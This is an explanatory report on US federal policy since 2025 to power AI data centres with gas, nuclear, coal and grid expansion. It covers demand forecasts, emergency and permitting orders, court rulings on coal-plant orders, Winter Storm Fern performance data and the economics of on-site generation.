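# The AI energy-dominance agenda: US policy to power data centres with gas, nuclear and a larger grid

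## Why AI made electricity a political issue

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has tried to expand American gas, nuclear and grid capacity so that a shortage of electricity does not hold back artificial intelligence. This is part of a wider policy the administration calls energy dominance, which means producing as much energy as possible at home, chiefly from fossil fuels and nuclear power. Much of the US technology industry supports the AI part of the policy because companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers. The biggest planned sites would each use more power than a million homes. Opponents object to the emissions, the pollution near the plants and the cost.

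### Units, institutions and queues

Figures in this dispute come in two units. A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which energy flows, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of energy. A data centre with a 1 GW grid connection would use 8.76 TWh a year if it drew the full gigawatt every hour. In practice it probably uses about half that, because operators ask for spare capacity to cover failures and maintenance. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, puts average use of a connection at around 50%, but cautions that good records are scarce. Because developers announce projects in gigawatts, converting their announcements to annual consumption by multiplying by 8.76 gives roughly double the likely figure, even if every site is built.

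Several institutions share the decisions about what gets built and who pays. Utilities own the local wires, sell power to homes and businesses, and in many states also own power plants. State regulators set utilities' rates and approve much of their spending. In many regions, a grid operator runs the transmission grid and the wholesale market where generators sell their output. The largest, PJM, serves 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, though most of the Texas grid is outside its jurisdiction.

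None of these bodies licenses data centres as such. According to the Biden White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), federal law does not expressly regulate them, but a builder may need approvals under the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act, and a new transmission line to the site may need a federal environmental review. A president who wants more electricity therefore controls only part of the process.

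Interconnection is the study, approval and building work that connects a power plant, or a very large customer, to the grid. Engineers check whether the new connection would overload existing lines, and someone must then build and pay for any upgrades. For power plants that opened between 2000 and 2007, the time from connection request to operation was typically less than two years. For those that opened in 2023, the median was five years. By the time Biden left office, more than 2,500 GW of proposed generation and storage was waiting to connect, and data-centre developers were asking for connections of 0.3 to 1 GW within one to three years.

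### How much electricity, and how uncertain

American electricity demand hardly grew in the decade before the AI boom. In 2025 it rose by 2%, more than three times the average rate of the previous ten years, and data centres accounted for about half of the increase, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use* (2026).

US data centres used 76 TWh of electricity in 2018, or 1.9% of the national total. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at more than 200 TWh, or 4.8%. This is a projection, since its source dates from December 2024, but it is reasonably consistent with Berkeley Lab's newer estimate of 192 TWh (4.7%) for 2024. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* gives a much higher figure, which it attributes to the IEA. Growth alone cannot explain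 the gap, because applying the article's 17% growth rate to Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh gives a 2025 share of about 5.4%. The two estimates must therefore differ in scope or method. Smith and colleagues built the Berkeley Lab estimate from server shipments and the power that each type of server draws, which makes it easy to check.

Forecasts differ far more. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, gives a range 60% higher than the institute's previous range. *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development* (Lai, 2025) cites a much lower forecast from the research firm BloombergNEF. Smith and colleagues compare several other forecasts with their own.

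| Forecast | Year | Data-centre use | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | 2030 | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI, 2026 | 2030 | about 390–800 TWh | 9–17% |
| IEA, early 2025 | 2030 | about 430 TWh | – |
| BloombergNEF, 2025 | 2035 | – | 8.6% |

The percentages are less comparable than they look because they use different national totals. Berkeley Lab's highest case projects more data-centre electricity use than EPRI's but a smaller share, because Smith and colleagues divide by a demand forecast from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability. That forecast is roughly 5,500 TWh in 2030, while EPRI's top figures imply a total nearer 4,700 TWh. The choice of forecast also matters politically. NERC expects demand outside data centres to grow by 926 TWh between 2024 and 2030, which would make data centres responsible for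 only a third of the growth. If NERC has overestimated that other demand, data centres will account for a larger share of a smaller increase.

Much of the uncertainty is about how heavily the servers will be used. When Smith and colleagues assumed that the servers answering users' requests would be busier and would draw more power while idle, their 2030 figure rose by more than 20% with the same number of servers.

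### Biden's order

Concern about powering AI predates Trump's return to office. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, Joe Biden signed EO 14141, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build data centres for the most advanced AI. He wanted permits completed by the end of 2025 and the sites running by the end of 2027. He also directed the Interior Department to find public land for power plants to serve the data centres, and at least five zones suited to geothermal energy.

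In return for this speed, builders had to match new AI infrastructure with new clean generation, and AI companies had to finance the power infrastructure themselves so that other customers' bills did not rise. The definition of "clean" excluded ordinary gas plants but included nuclear, geothermal, solar, wind and hydroelectric power, and fossil-fuel plants that capture at least 90% of their carbon dioxide and store it permanently.

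Biden's reasons were national security, economic competition and rivals already racing to catch up. Trump's officials gave much the same reasons a month later, but the two administrations disagreed about which fuels to use and how many conditions to attach.

### The argument in premises

The administration's case, which runs through the Trump White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 and its officials' speeches, comes down to five premises:

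1. Leadership in AI brings economic and military power.
2. Electricity limits how much computing a country can do.
3. China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States.
4. American rules, more than markets or equipment, hold back supply.
5. Data centres need dispatchable power, meaning generation that operators can turn on when they need it, such as gas.

If all five claims hold, the government should remove rules and favour gas, nuclear and perhaps coal. The first three can be tested against existing figures. The last two depend on what has slowed construction since 2025, including a shortage of gas turbines.

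Neither administration doubted the first premise, but its economic part is hard to quantify. The Biden White House found estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth over the next decade that ranged from 0.07% to 1.5% a year. AI would barely show up in the national accounts at the low end, but would be among the most important technologies in modern history at the high end. All of those estimates predate the AI systems of 2026, so the low end probably deserves less weight than it did. The military part rests on officials' judgement. Biden's order lists logistics, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity among the uses, but does not estimate the value of a lead.

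Electricity limits computing in some places. By January 2025 utilities had begun to see transmission bottlenecks slow data centres in Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecast in 2025 that data centres for AI and cryptocurrency would add 33 GW of demand by 2031, more than a third of its grid's record demand. The strain varies by region. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares projected data-centre demand in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. The ratio is above 0.25 in Oregon, between 0.20 and 0.30 in Virginia and below 0.10 in Texas. The projection covers only six companies, which may be why it shows less strain in Texas than ERCOT's forecast suggests.

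National forecasts do not show whether power is the main limit on data-centre growth. Smith and colleagues start from the number of chips that manufacturers expect to ship and do not model the grid, so their 649 TWh is what data centres would use if none ran short of power. The supply of chips is also a limit. The Trump White House wants stricter enforcement of its controls on exports of AI computing hardware, a policy that makes sense only if a country with plenty of electricity can still run short of chips.

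China is clearly adding generating capacity faster than the United States. Its National Energy Administration reported about 277 GW of new solar, including rooftops, and about 80 GW of new wind for 2024. American developers added 30.8 GW of large-scale solar that year, a US record, according to Enerdata. The Biden White House also noted how fast China builds, and that its regional grids are younger than those elsewhere and so need less investment.

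The Trump White House is less convincing when it claims in its plan that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. Developers added 58 GW in 2002 alone, 57 GW of it gas, according to the EIA (2025), the federal agency for energy statistics. For 2026 they planned about 85 GW, made up of 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of battery storage, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas, though projects can be delayed. Demand did stagnate for the decade or so before the AI boom, which gave companies little reason to build power plants.

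The amount of electricity a gigawatt of capacity generates also depends on the source. Solar panels produce nothing at night and average perhaps a quarter of their rated output over a year, while batteries only store electricity generated elsewhere. Roughly, the 43.4 GW of planned solar would yield about 95 TWh a year, and the 6.3 GW of gas could yield up to 55 TWh if it ran constantly. The same adjustment to China's additions shrinks its lead in energy terms but doesn't come close to removing it.

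So the third premise holds, but it supports the administration's case less than the administration needs. China's lead in building power has not yet become a lead in AI. The Trump White House itself describes the United States as the world leader in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models. The danger is that American companies could one day have the chips without the electricity to run them. The comparison with China also fits poorly with a plan to build gas plants, since so much of what China adds is wind and solar. Its data centres, though, still ran mostly on coal when the Biden White House looked at them.

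### Who makes the case, and what they stand to gain

In February 2025 Trump created the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body, to coordinate the policy. Its chair is Doug Burgum, the Interior Secretary and a former governor of oil-producing North Dakota. Gulf News' *US President Donald Trump creates energy council to power AI race* (2025) quotes him as saying at the signing that "the only way we win is with more electricity". Trump told reporters that AI plants needed "at least double the electricity we have right now". Taken literally, that is more than twelve times what Berkeley Lab expects all American data centres to use in 2030.

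Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, founded the fracking company Liberty Energy and sat on the board of Oklo, a reactor start-up. He gave up both posts to join the government. He has compared the development of AI to the Manhattan Project. He and Burgum still hold office.

The two White House advisers closest to the technology industry have left those posts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, stepped down as AI and crypto "czar" in March 2026, Reuters reported, and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, left at the end of June, as the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) had reported he would. Lai reported that both men had spent months collecting detailed advice from AI companies for the Action Plan. Critics of Sacks, including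 the watchdog group Revolving Door Project in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), point to his extensive AI investments and accuse him of steering policy to the industry's benefit. Such an interest is a reason to prefer forecasts from people who don't sell chips or power, though it doesn't make the electricity argument false.

The industry was still represented after Sacks and Krishnan left. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen joined the advisory council in March 2026, according to The Daily Signal. All three stand to gain from a larger power supply. Nvidia cannot keep selling chips to data centres that have no power, Meta needs electricity for its own sites, and Andreessen's firm has money in AI companies. Gas producers also gain a customer that uses fuel day and night, and reactor start-ups gain buyers rich enough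 to place early orders for untried designs.

The administration and the AI companies do not all want the same power plants. The administration has pressed for coal as well as gas and nuclear, and Wright has called wind and solar unreliable and costly. Several large AI companies have promised to buy carbon-free power. EPRI expects gas to supply most of the new demand under its standard policy assumptions, but finds that such promises shift investment towards low-emission plants and storage. Chen and colleagues used a language model to search corporate reports, policy documents and news coverage. They found that Google and Meta chose sites based on renewable power, while Microsoft and Oracle chose them based on regulation and tax incentives.

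That is fairly weak evidence of which energy source a company will choose when it needs power quickly, because companies tend to describe themselves favourably and one of the paper's authors works at Meta. The need for speed may be a better predictor. Crosier and colleagues call renewable projects the fastest way to add capacity, although permits and local opposition can delay them for years. Solar and batteries made up nearly four-fifths of the capacity that developers planned for 2026. An AI company that wants to open a data centre on time therefore has a reason to choose them, whatever its views on the climate.

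## The federal programme of 2025

Trump left wind and solar out of his energy programme from the first day. He worked mainly through executive orders, which are presidential instructions that bind federal agencies but not companies or states. These orders cannot create powers or money that Congress has not granted, so they can speed up construction only where an agency already has a legal power it can use.

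### The energy emergency

On 20 January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency under the National Emergencies Act. The White House's *Executive Order 14156* (2025) told agencies to use any emergency powers they had under existing law to speed up energy projects. The most practical of these powers concern permits. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for building in rivers and wetlands, has faster procedures for emergencies, as do the wildlife agencies that check for harm to endangered species. Trump told agencies to use these procedures as far as the law allowed and to report every 30 days on actions that might qualify.

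He defined "energy" as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals. The list omits wind and sunlight, so wind and solar farms do not get the order's faster treatment. He did not mention AI by name, though he warned of high demand from "the next generation of technology". In January 2026 he extended the emergency for another year (Federal Register, 2026).

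Fifteen states, led by Washington, sued in May 2025. They argue that Trump exceeded his legal powers and that the agencies carried out his order arbitrarily, according to Climate Case Chart's *Washington v. Trump*. In their complaint, published in the Maryland Attorney General's *Washington v Trump*, they point out that American energy production was at a record high when he declared the emergency. The Washington State Attorney General adds that agencies had previously reserved emergency procedures for disasters such as hurricanes and large oil spills. Record production makes a general energy shortage hard to believe, but a particular region could still have too few power plants.

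In January 2026 the states added the Interior Department to the suit, accusing it of skipping environmental reviews for fossil-fuel projects, as E&E News' *Blue states sue Interior for bypassing NEPA, ESA* reported. In March the government asked the judge to dismiss the case. While considering that request, the judge asked how courts should handle one presidential order that leads to hundreds of agency decisions, according to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*. If the court will not review the order itself, the states may have to challenge permits one at a time.

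### The council

Trump set up the National Energy Dominance Council (NEDC) on 14 February 2025, through the White House's *Executive Order 14213* (2025). Burgum chairs it, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright is vice chair. The 17 other named members include the secretaries of State, Defense and the Treasury and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The council does not include FERC, the states or the grid operators, although they make many of the decisions about what connects to the grid.

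The council can advise the president and coordinate agencies, but it cannot issue a permit or overrule a regulator. Trump gave it 100 days to recommend ways to add electricity capacity quickly under existing law. He suggested building gas pipelines to New England and California, reopening closed power plants, and deploying small modular reactors. He also gave its chair a seat on the National Security Council.

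The council's influence comes from its position inside the White House, where its staff can press agencies to act. Richard Goldberg, the senior counsellor who helped create it, told Cai and Lefebvre (2025), in *Inside the White House's National Energy Dominance Council*, that it was working with companies to cut the time needed to start projects from years to days. That may be possible for a federal approval that is waiting for a signature, but not for a whole power plant, which still has to wait for equipment and a grid connection.

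### Keeping old plants open

On 8 April 2025 Trump signed orders on coal and on grid reliability. In the coal order he promoted mining and asked officials to identify regions where coal plants could supply AI data centres. The grid order had more immediate consequences. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens the Reliability and Security*, he told the Energy Secretary to issue emergency orders faster and develop a single method for measuring each region's reserve margin, the spare capacity beyond expected peak demand. The Secretary would then use the results to stop important plants from closing, or from switching fuels if that reduced dependable capacity.

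Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the legal basis for this, lets the Energy Department order a plant to run during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generation. Unlike the rest of the programme, these orders directly bind private companies. By September 2026 the department had issued them to about half a dozen coal plants, in Michigan, Indiana, Colorado, Florida and Washington state, and to an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania, according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026).

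The main test case is J.H. Campbell, a 64-year-old coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the closure after finding that the replacement plants would be cleaner, cheaper and more than sufficient. Shortly before that date, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay open.

On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled unanimously in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard read section 202(c) as a last resort, which applies when a risk of inadequate supply calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. States decide which plants to build and close, and the department's reading would have let it choose their power sources.

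The ruling did not close the plant. On 13 November Wright issued a seventh order for Campbell, which runs until 12 February 2027. Each order lasts about 90 days, but the court took more than 15 months to rule on the first. The department can therefore keep a plant open for years even if it loses every case, unless a court blocks an order while it is still in force.

Keeping Campbell open had cost Consumers Energy more than $300 million by November, according to Walton (2026) in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. That is roughly $17 million a month. The company wants to recover the cost from ratepayers, and FERC was considering who should pay when the court ruled.

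The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) credits Trump with saving more than 17 GW of coal capacity from closure in 2025. Campbell and the two Indiana plants covered by the emergency orders have a combined capacity of about 2.5 GW, so most of the 17 GW must be at plants that stayed open without an order.

### Reactors for AI

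Trump signed four nuclear orders on 23 May 2025. The one that deals most directly with AI covers military bases and Energy Department land, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* sets out its terms:

- The Army must have a reactor running at a domestic base within three years.
- The Energy Department must choose sites and work with companies to deploy an advanced reactor that powers AI infrastructure within 30 months, or by late November 2027.
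- The department must treat AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities.
- It must also set aside at least 20 tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium, a more concentrated fuel that many new designs need, for private reactors that power AI at its sites.

The president has strong legal authority here, because he commands both departments and they control the land. But a reactor also needs a finished design and a company willing to pay for it, and he can't order either. The fuel bank addresses one obstacle, which is that few suppliers make this type of uranium.

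Another order set a goal of three test reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026, and a third called for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030. The fourth directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, to rewrite its rules and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Congress requires the commission to find a reactor safe, so Trump cannot waive that finding, though he can demand a faster decision.

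### The Action Plan and the permitting order

On 23 July 2025 the White House released the AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order on data-centre permits the same day. The plan is a list of non-binding recommendations, though people often treat it and the order as one policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said agencies could carry out the plan in six months to a year.

The text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, blames the permitting system for making it "almost impossible" to build at the speed AI requires. Its main proposals on permits are:

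- **Exemptions from environmental review.** The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the effects of a project before they approve it. Agencies can exempt types of action that normally do no significant harm, and the White House wants such exemptions for data centres.
- **FAST-41.** This process, named after a 2015 transport law, puts large projects on a public dashboard with a timetable for each federal permit. The White House wants it to cover all eligible data centres and their power plants.
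- **A nationwide Clean Water Act permit.** Builders who fill in wetlands or streams normally need a permit from the Army Corps. A nationwide permit would approve data centres as a class, and builders would not have to notify the Corps before they started.
- **Federal land.** Agencies would identify sites for data centres and for the power plants that supply them.

These changes would help a project only if it needs federal permits, land or money. A data centre on private land that avoids wetlands and buys its power from a utility may need little from the federal government. *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* (Plautz and Marshall, 2025) quotes James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, as saying that the exemptions could speed up projects but were no "silver bullet", because opponents can still ask a court whether a review was adequate. He also saw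 a practical problem, because the administration was repealing the NEPA regulations that agencies would normally use to create exemptions. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, objected that communities would learn less about the data centres planned near them.

The grid proposals come in three stages. To stabilise the grid, the government would keep existing plants from closing early, draw on backup generators when demand peaks, and hold every region to national standards for adequate capacity. To optimise it, operators would upgrade lines to carry more power, and large customers would cut their use at critical times. To grow it, grid operators would connect dispatchable plants first, along with new kinds of geothermal and nuclear power, and power markets would pay more for reliability.

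The middle stage has the widest appeal. Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies called its ideas for existing lines "encouraging", although he warned that favouring fossil fuels in the connection queue could slow new supply. Limits on federal power constrain the other two stages. Capacity planning belongs largely to the states, as the D.C. Circuit stressed in the Campbell case, and connection rules belong to FERC and the grid operators, which is why the Energy Department turned to FERC in October 2025. In his speech on the day the plan was released, Trump promised that the country would build as much new capacity as China that year. China's new wind and solar capacity in 2024 alone was more than four times all the capacity that American developers planned to add in 2026.

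Unlike the plan, the permitting order binds agencies. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, agencies had ten days to report their existing NEPA exemptions, and a White House office would work with them on new ones. Projects that get less than half their money from federal sources would generally fall outside NEPA, unless an agency had significant control over them. The EPA had to streamline its permitting rules and find polluted former industrial sites suitable for data centres. Trump asked only for a decision on whether the nationwide water permit was needed.

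Trump revoked EO 14141, Biden's order of January 2025, which had set requirements on clean generation and on who pays for power infrastructure. The government continued to offer federal land for data centres, but without those conditions.

### Obstructing wind and solar during a shortage

The main objection to this programme is that the administration declared a shortage of electricity while obstructing two of the quickest sources to build. On the day he declared the emergency, Trump stopped federal approvals for wind projects. A judge ruled in December 2025 that the halt was unlawful, and the government later dropped its appeal, according to the Washington State Attorney General. The Pentagon stopped the security reviews that any turbine over 200 feet tall must pass. The companies and states that sued said this held up more than 155 onshore projects. News From The States reported that another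 judge had ordered the reviews to resume.

The Interior Department added requirements for wind and solar projects on federal land. In July 2025 Trump signed a law that phases out their tax credits, and three days later he ordered further limits on the subsidies, according to Newsday. BloombergNEF estimated that the law would cut new wind, solar and storage capacity through 2030 by 23%, or about 117 GW. In June 2026 a judge refused to end a suit by renewable developers against the administration's wind and solar policies and found that the developers were likely to win (Farah, 2026, *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies*).

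Harry Godfrey of Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy business group, told Plautz and Marshall that officials talked about abundance but were "creating scarcity". His members sell what the administration is blocking, but the lead times for new plants support his claim. In 2025 a new gas plant took at least five years because of equipment backlogs, and advanced reactors were further off. When solar farms that could open sooner are cancelled, neither can replace the lost power before the end of the decade.

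### What happened in Winter Storm Fern

The administration replies that capacity is of little use if it cannot run when people most need power. Wright cites Winter Storm Fern, which brought severe cold to much of the country in late January 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026), fossil fuels supplied 71% of electricity across six grid regions at the peak on 25 January, while wind supplied 8% and solar 2%. Wind farms were running at about 23% of their maximum output and solar farms at 11%.

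Grid planners give each type of plant an accredited capacity, the output they count on at peak and pay for. For wind, this is always below the maximum. In *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation*, Goggin (2026) compared accredited capacity with actual output at peak in PJM, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool, which covers the central plains.

| Source | Accredited (GW) | Actual (GW) | Actual as share of accredited |
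|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 166.1 | 114.1 | 69% |
| Coal | 84.5 | 77.6 | 92% |
| Wind | 17.7 | 35.8 | 202% |
| Solar | 3.4 | 2.6 | 76% |

Wind did far better than planners expected, though not everywhere. In PJM it delivered only 45% of its accredited capacity. Gas did worse, but the table probably overstates how much of it failed. Some gas plants may have been idle because the grid didn't need them, and others switched to oil when gas became expensive. In MISO, gas output was 37% below its accredited level, while only 7% of gas capacity broke down or cut output on the day. Goggin wrote the paper for the Niskanen Center, which had filed a brief against the Campbell order. Even on his figures, gas and coal together produced about five times as much as wind and solar, so these regions could not have got through the storm without them.

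Batteries can cover short peaks in demand but cannot replace fuel during long cold spells. The Institute for Energy Research, a group that favours fossil fuels, notes that they run for only a few hours and supplied only 1.5% of Texas's power early one morning during Winter Storm Fern. That single reading does not capture their value as reserves, and ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) credits a new market design with making better use of them in that role. Gas supply also had problems during the storm. For several days, all gas-fired generation in New England depended on deliveries of liquefied gas, according to Power Magazine.

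The storm provides less support for the emergency orders covering old coal plants. Campbell and the two Indiana plants together ran at roughly 1 GW, little more than 1% of the coal power in Goggin's table. Wright said that Trump's actions to save coal had saved hundreds of lives, but nearly all of that coal power came from other plants. MISO had more than 1 GW to spare throughout the storm and reached only the second of its five emergency steps, so Goggin concluded that it could have managed without the three plants.

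In their joint review, FERC and the reliability body NERC list the department's emergency orders among the reasons the grid held, and NERC's president said the system had come "close to the edge". Those orders included many issued during the storm, some of which let data centres and other sites run backup generators, so the review does not show that Campbell was needed. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that better preparation and transfers of power between regions also played key roles.

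The reliability argument is therefore a good reason to keep enough dispatchable plants for the worst days and pay them to be available, but it is no reason to block wind farms. During Fern, gas prices at many eastern trading hubs rose above $100 per million British thermal units, at least 30 times the 2025 average, and wind power reduced the amount of gas that power plants had to buy.

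## Gas plants, reactors and transmission lines: what has been built

The United States fell far short of Trump's promise to match China's new generating capacity in 2025. American developers added 53 GW that year, the most since 2002, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). China had added nearly seven times as much in wind and solar alone the year before. Most of the new American capacity came from sources the administration does not favour.

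| Source | Added in 2025 (GW) | Change in year to 30 September 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27.2 | +27.6 |
| Batteries | 15 | +18.2 |
| Wind | under 5.9 | +10.0 |
| Gas | – | +5.8 |
| Nuclear | – | 0 |
| Coal | – | −2.7 |

The right-hand column uses EIA data reported in Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). The two periods overlap by three months, so the columns should not be added together. Solar and batteries made up about three-quarters of the new capacity in the later period, and gas less than a tenth. The gap is narrower when measured by electricity generated. At typical rates of use, the new solar would generate about 60 TWh a year, compared with 30 TWh each from the new wind and the new gas.

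From June to September 2026, US gas plants produced a record 722 TWh, up 4% on a year earlier, while renewable output rose 13% to 380 TWh, according to EconoTimes' *US natural gas power generation hits summer record, EIA says* (2026). Renewables therefore added about 44 TWh, compared with about 28 TWh for gas.

These figures are weak evidence of whether Trump's programme works. Most plants that opened in 2025 and 2026 were already under way when he took office. His tax law also gave developers a reason to hurry, because a wind or solar project had to start construction by July 2026, or open by the end of 2027, to keep its tax credit. Plans for new plants are a better guide to the effect of his policies.

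### Gas: mostly plans so far

At the start of 2025, the EIA expected developers to build 23 GW of gas capacity between 2026 and 2030. By July 2026 it expected 66 GW, as Storrow reported in *Trump and AI spark a natural gas boom* (2026). He attributes the increase to both Trump's policies and AI. Their separate effects are hard to estimate, since data-centre companies would probably have wanted more gas power under any president.

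Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks energy projects worldwide, counts projects at every stage from first announcement to construction. Its August 2026 figures appear in Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*. The operating figure below is the EIA's for the end of 2025, and the Chinese total comes from Oil & Gas Watch's *AI boom makes U.S. top builder of new gas-fired power plants* (2026).

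| Stage | US gas (GW) | Of which for data centres (GW) | China gas (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 512 | – | – |
| Under construction | 52 | 16.9 | 24 |
| Announced or preparing to build | 326 | 172 | 108 |

The United States leads China in building gas plants by about two to one, but only 9% of the gas capacity meant for data centres was under construction. Heatmap News' *The U.S. Is Building Natural Gas Power Twice as Fast as China* (2026) cautions that many of the other projects are at an early stage and may never open. Nearly a third of all planned capacity is in Texas, where the governor halted construction of new data centres in August 2026.

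Official data give a much smaller total. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) uses developers' reports to the EIA to count about 285 GW of planned and unfinished projects of every type, less than Global Energy Monitor counts for gas alone. Presumably many of the announced gas projects are not yet firm enough to report. Taylor and Reolfi work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for clean power, but their data also show that developers rarely cancel gas projects. Of the 51.6 GW of fossil-fuel capacity planned at the start of 2025, developers cancelled 2.9% that year, compared with 4.7% for renewables and storage.

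The country has built gas plants faster than this before, when developers opened more than 150 GW in four years in the early 2000s. Turbines are now hard to get. Martos reports that the three leading manufacturers have growing backlogs and delivery times of several years, and other estimates of the wait range from four to seven years, depending on the model. A company that ordered a turbine in December 2026 could therefore wait until at least the end of 2030. Martos also estimates that all the plants in development would cost more than $647 billion, or about $1.7 billion per gigawatt.

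In the year to September 2027, developers plan to add only 1.7 GW of gas after retirements, compared with 24.3 GW of batteries. To reach the EIA's 66 GW, they would have to open most of that capacity between 2028 and 2030, at roughly three times the recent pace. This is a problem for the administration's claim that rules hold back supply more than markets or equipment do, since a faster permit helps a gas developer only if a turbine is available.

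### Why data centres build their own power plants

Some developers avoid the turbine queue by buying reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines, or small turbines derived from jet engines. They often install these at the data centre to supply it directly, an arrangement called on-site generation. The electricity usually costs more than grid power, but the data centre can open sooner.

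Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, calculated how much that time is worth. They modelled a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips training AI models. It needs a supply of about 131 MW and must have enough power for at least 99% of the hours in a year. They then compared the cost of supplying it in thousands of locations across the country with:

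- a grid connection, which takes 2.5 to 5 years depending on the state;
- an on-site gas plant with diesel backup, which takes about four years because of the wait for turbines;
- on-site solar panels and batteries, which take two years.

Two designs were considered for the solar option. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, while the grid uses alternating current. A data centre that runs entirely on direct current needs much less conversion equipment, which cuts the energy cost by 18% on average.

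The usual way to compare power sources is to divide the lifetime cost of a plant by the electricity it delivers, discounting both to allow for the time value of money. Newkirk and colleagues added the value of the computing lost while the chips wait for power:

**Adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + running costs + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered**

If lost computing is valued at $2.40 per chip-hour, the market price for renting an H100, a year's delay for 100,000 chips costs about $2.1 billion. The data centre would use roughly 0.9 TWh of electricity a year, which would cost about $50 million at Houston's grid price of 5.5 cents per kWh. On-site solar and batteries in West Texas would cost 27 cents per kWh, or about $240 million a year. A one-year delay would therefore cost as much as 11 years of the $190 million annual premium for solar and batteries.

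If the cost of waiting is excluded, the grid is usually the cheapest option, and gas is cheaper than solar at large sites in most places. Including that cost changes the results, which also depend on how quickly a gas plant can open.

| Cheapest option | Gas takes 4 years | Gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries | 85% of locations | 56% |
| Grid connection | 15% | 9% |
| On-site gas | almost none | 35% |

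In the median location, solar and batteries beat the grid once a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61, so the result does not depend on a very high value for computing.

Newkirk and colleagues make a good case that speed matters more than the price of electricity, but their case for solar is weaker. They acknowledge that some of the direct-current equipment is not yet on sale and that nobody has tested a complete system at this scale. A solar site also needs hundreds or thousands of acres, which they assume the developer can get without delay. Their figures for grid waits come from power plants seeking connections, and data centres may face different waits.

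They may also overstate the cost of delay. A company that expects to wait three years for power can buy its chips later or install them elsewhere, so it need not lose their full rental value. A lower cost of delay would favour grid power most, since grid connections often take the longest.

The model also leaves out engines and treats a gas plant as a three- or four-year project. Companies can rent turbines or buy engines and have them running much sooner, which probably explains why so many companies choose gas even though the paper favours solar. The fifth premise of the administration's case, that data centres need dispatchable power, looks too strong. Data centres need a reliable supply, and in sunny regions solar panels with enough batteries can provide one, though at some expense.

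### Reactors: a first chain reaction is not a power station

The administration's nuclear programme covers restarts of closed plants, small test reactors and new large reactors. None of these increased the country's nuclear capacity in the year to September 2026.

Restarting a closed reactor is the quickest option because the plant already exists. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists federal support for two restarts: the 800 MW Palisades plant in Michigan and the 835 MW Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly part of Three Mile Island. Crane's owner, Constellation, has estimated the cost at $1.6 billion, or about $1.9 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the average for the planned gas plants. It aimed to reopen the plant in 2027, with Microsoft buying the power. But few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart, so restarts cannot supply much of the growth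 in demand.

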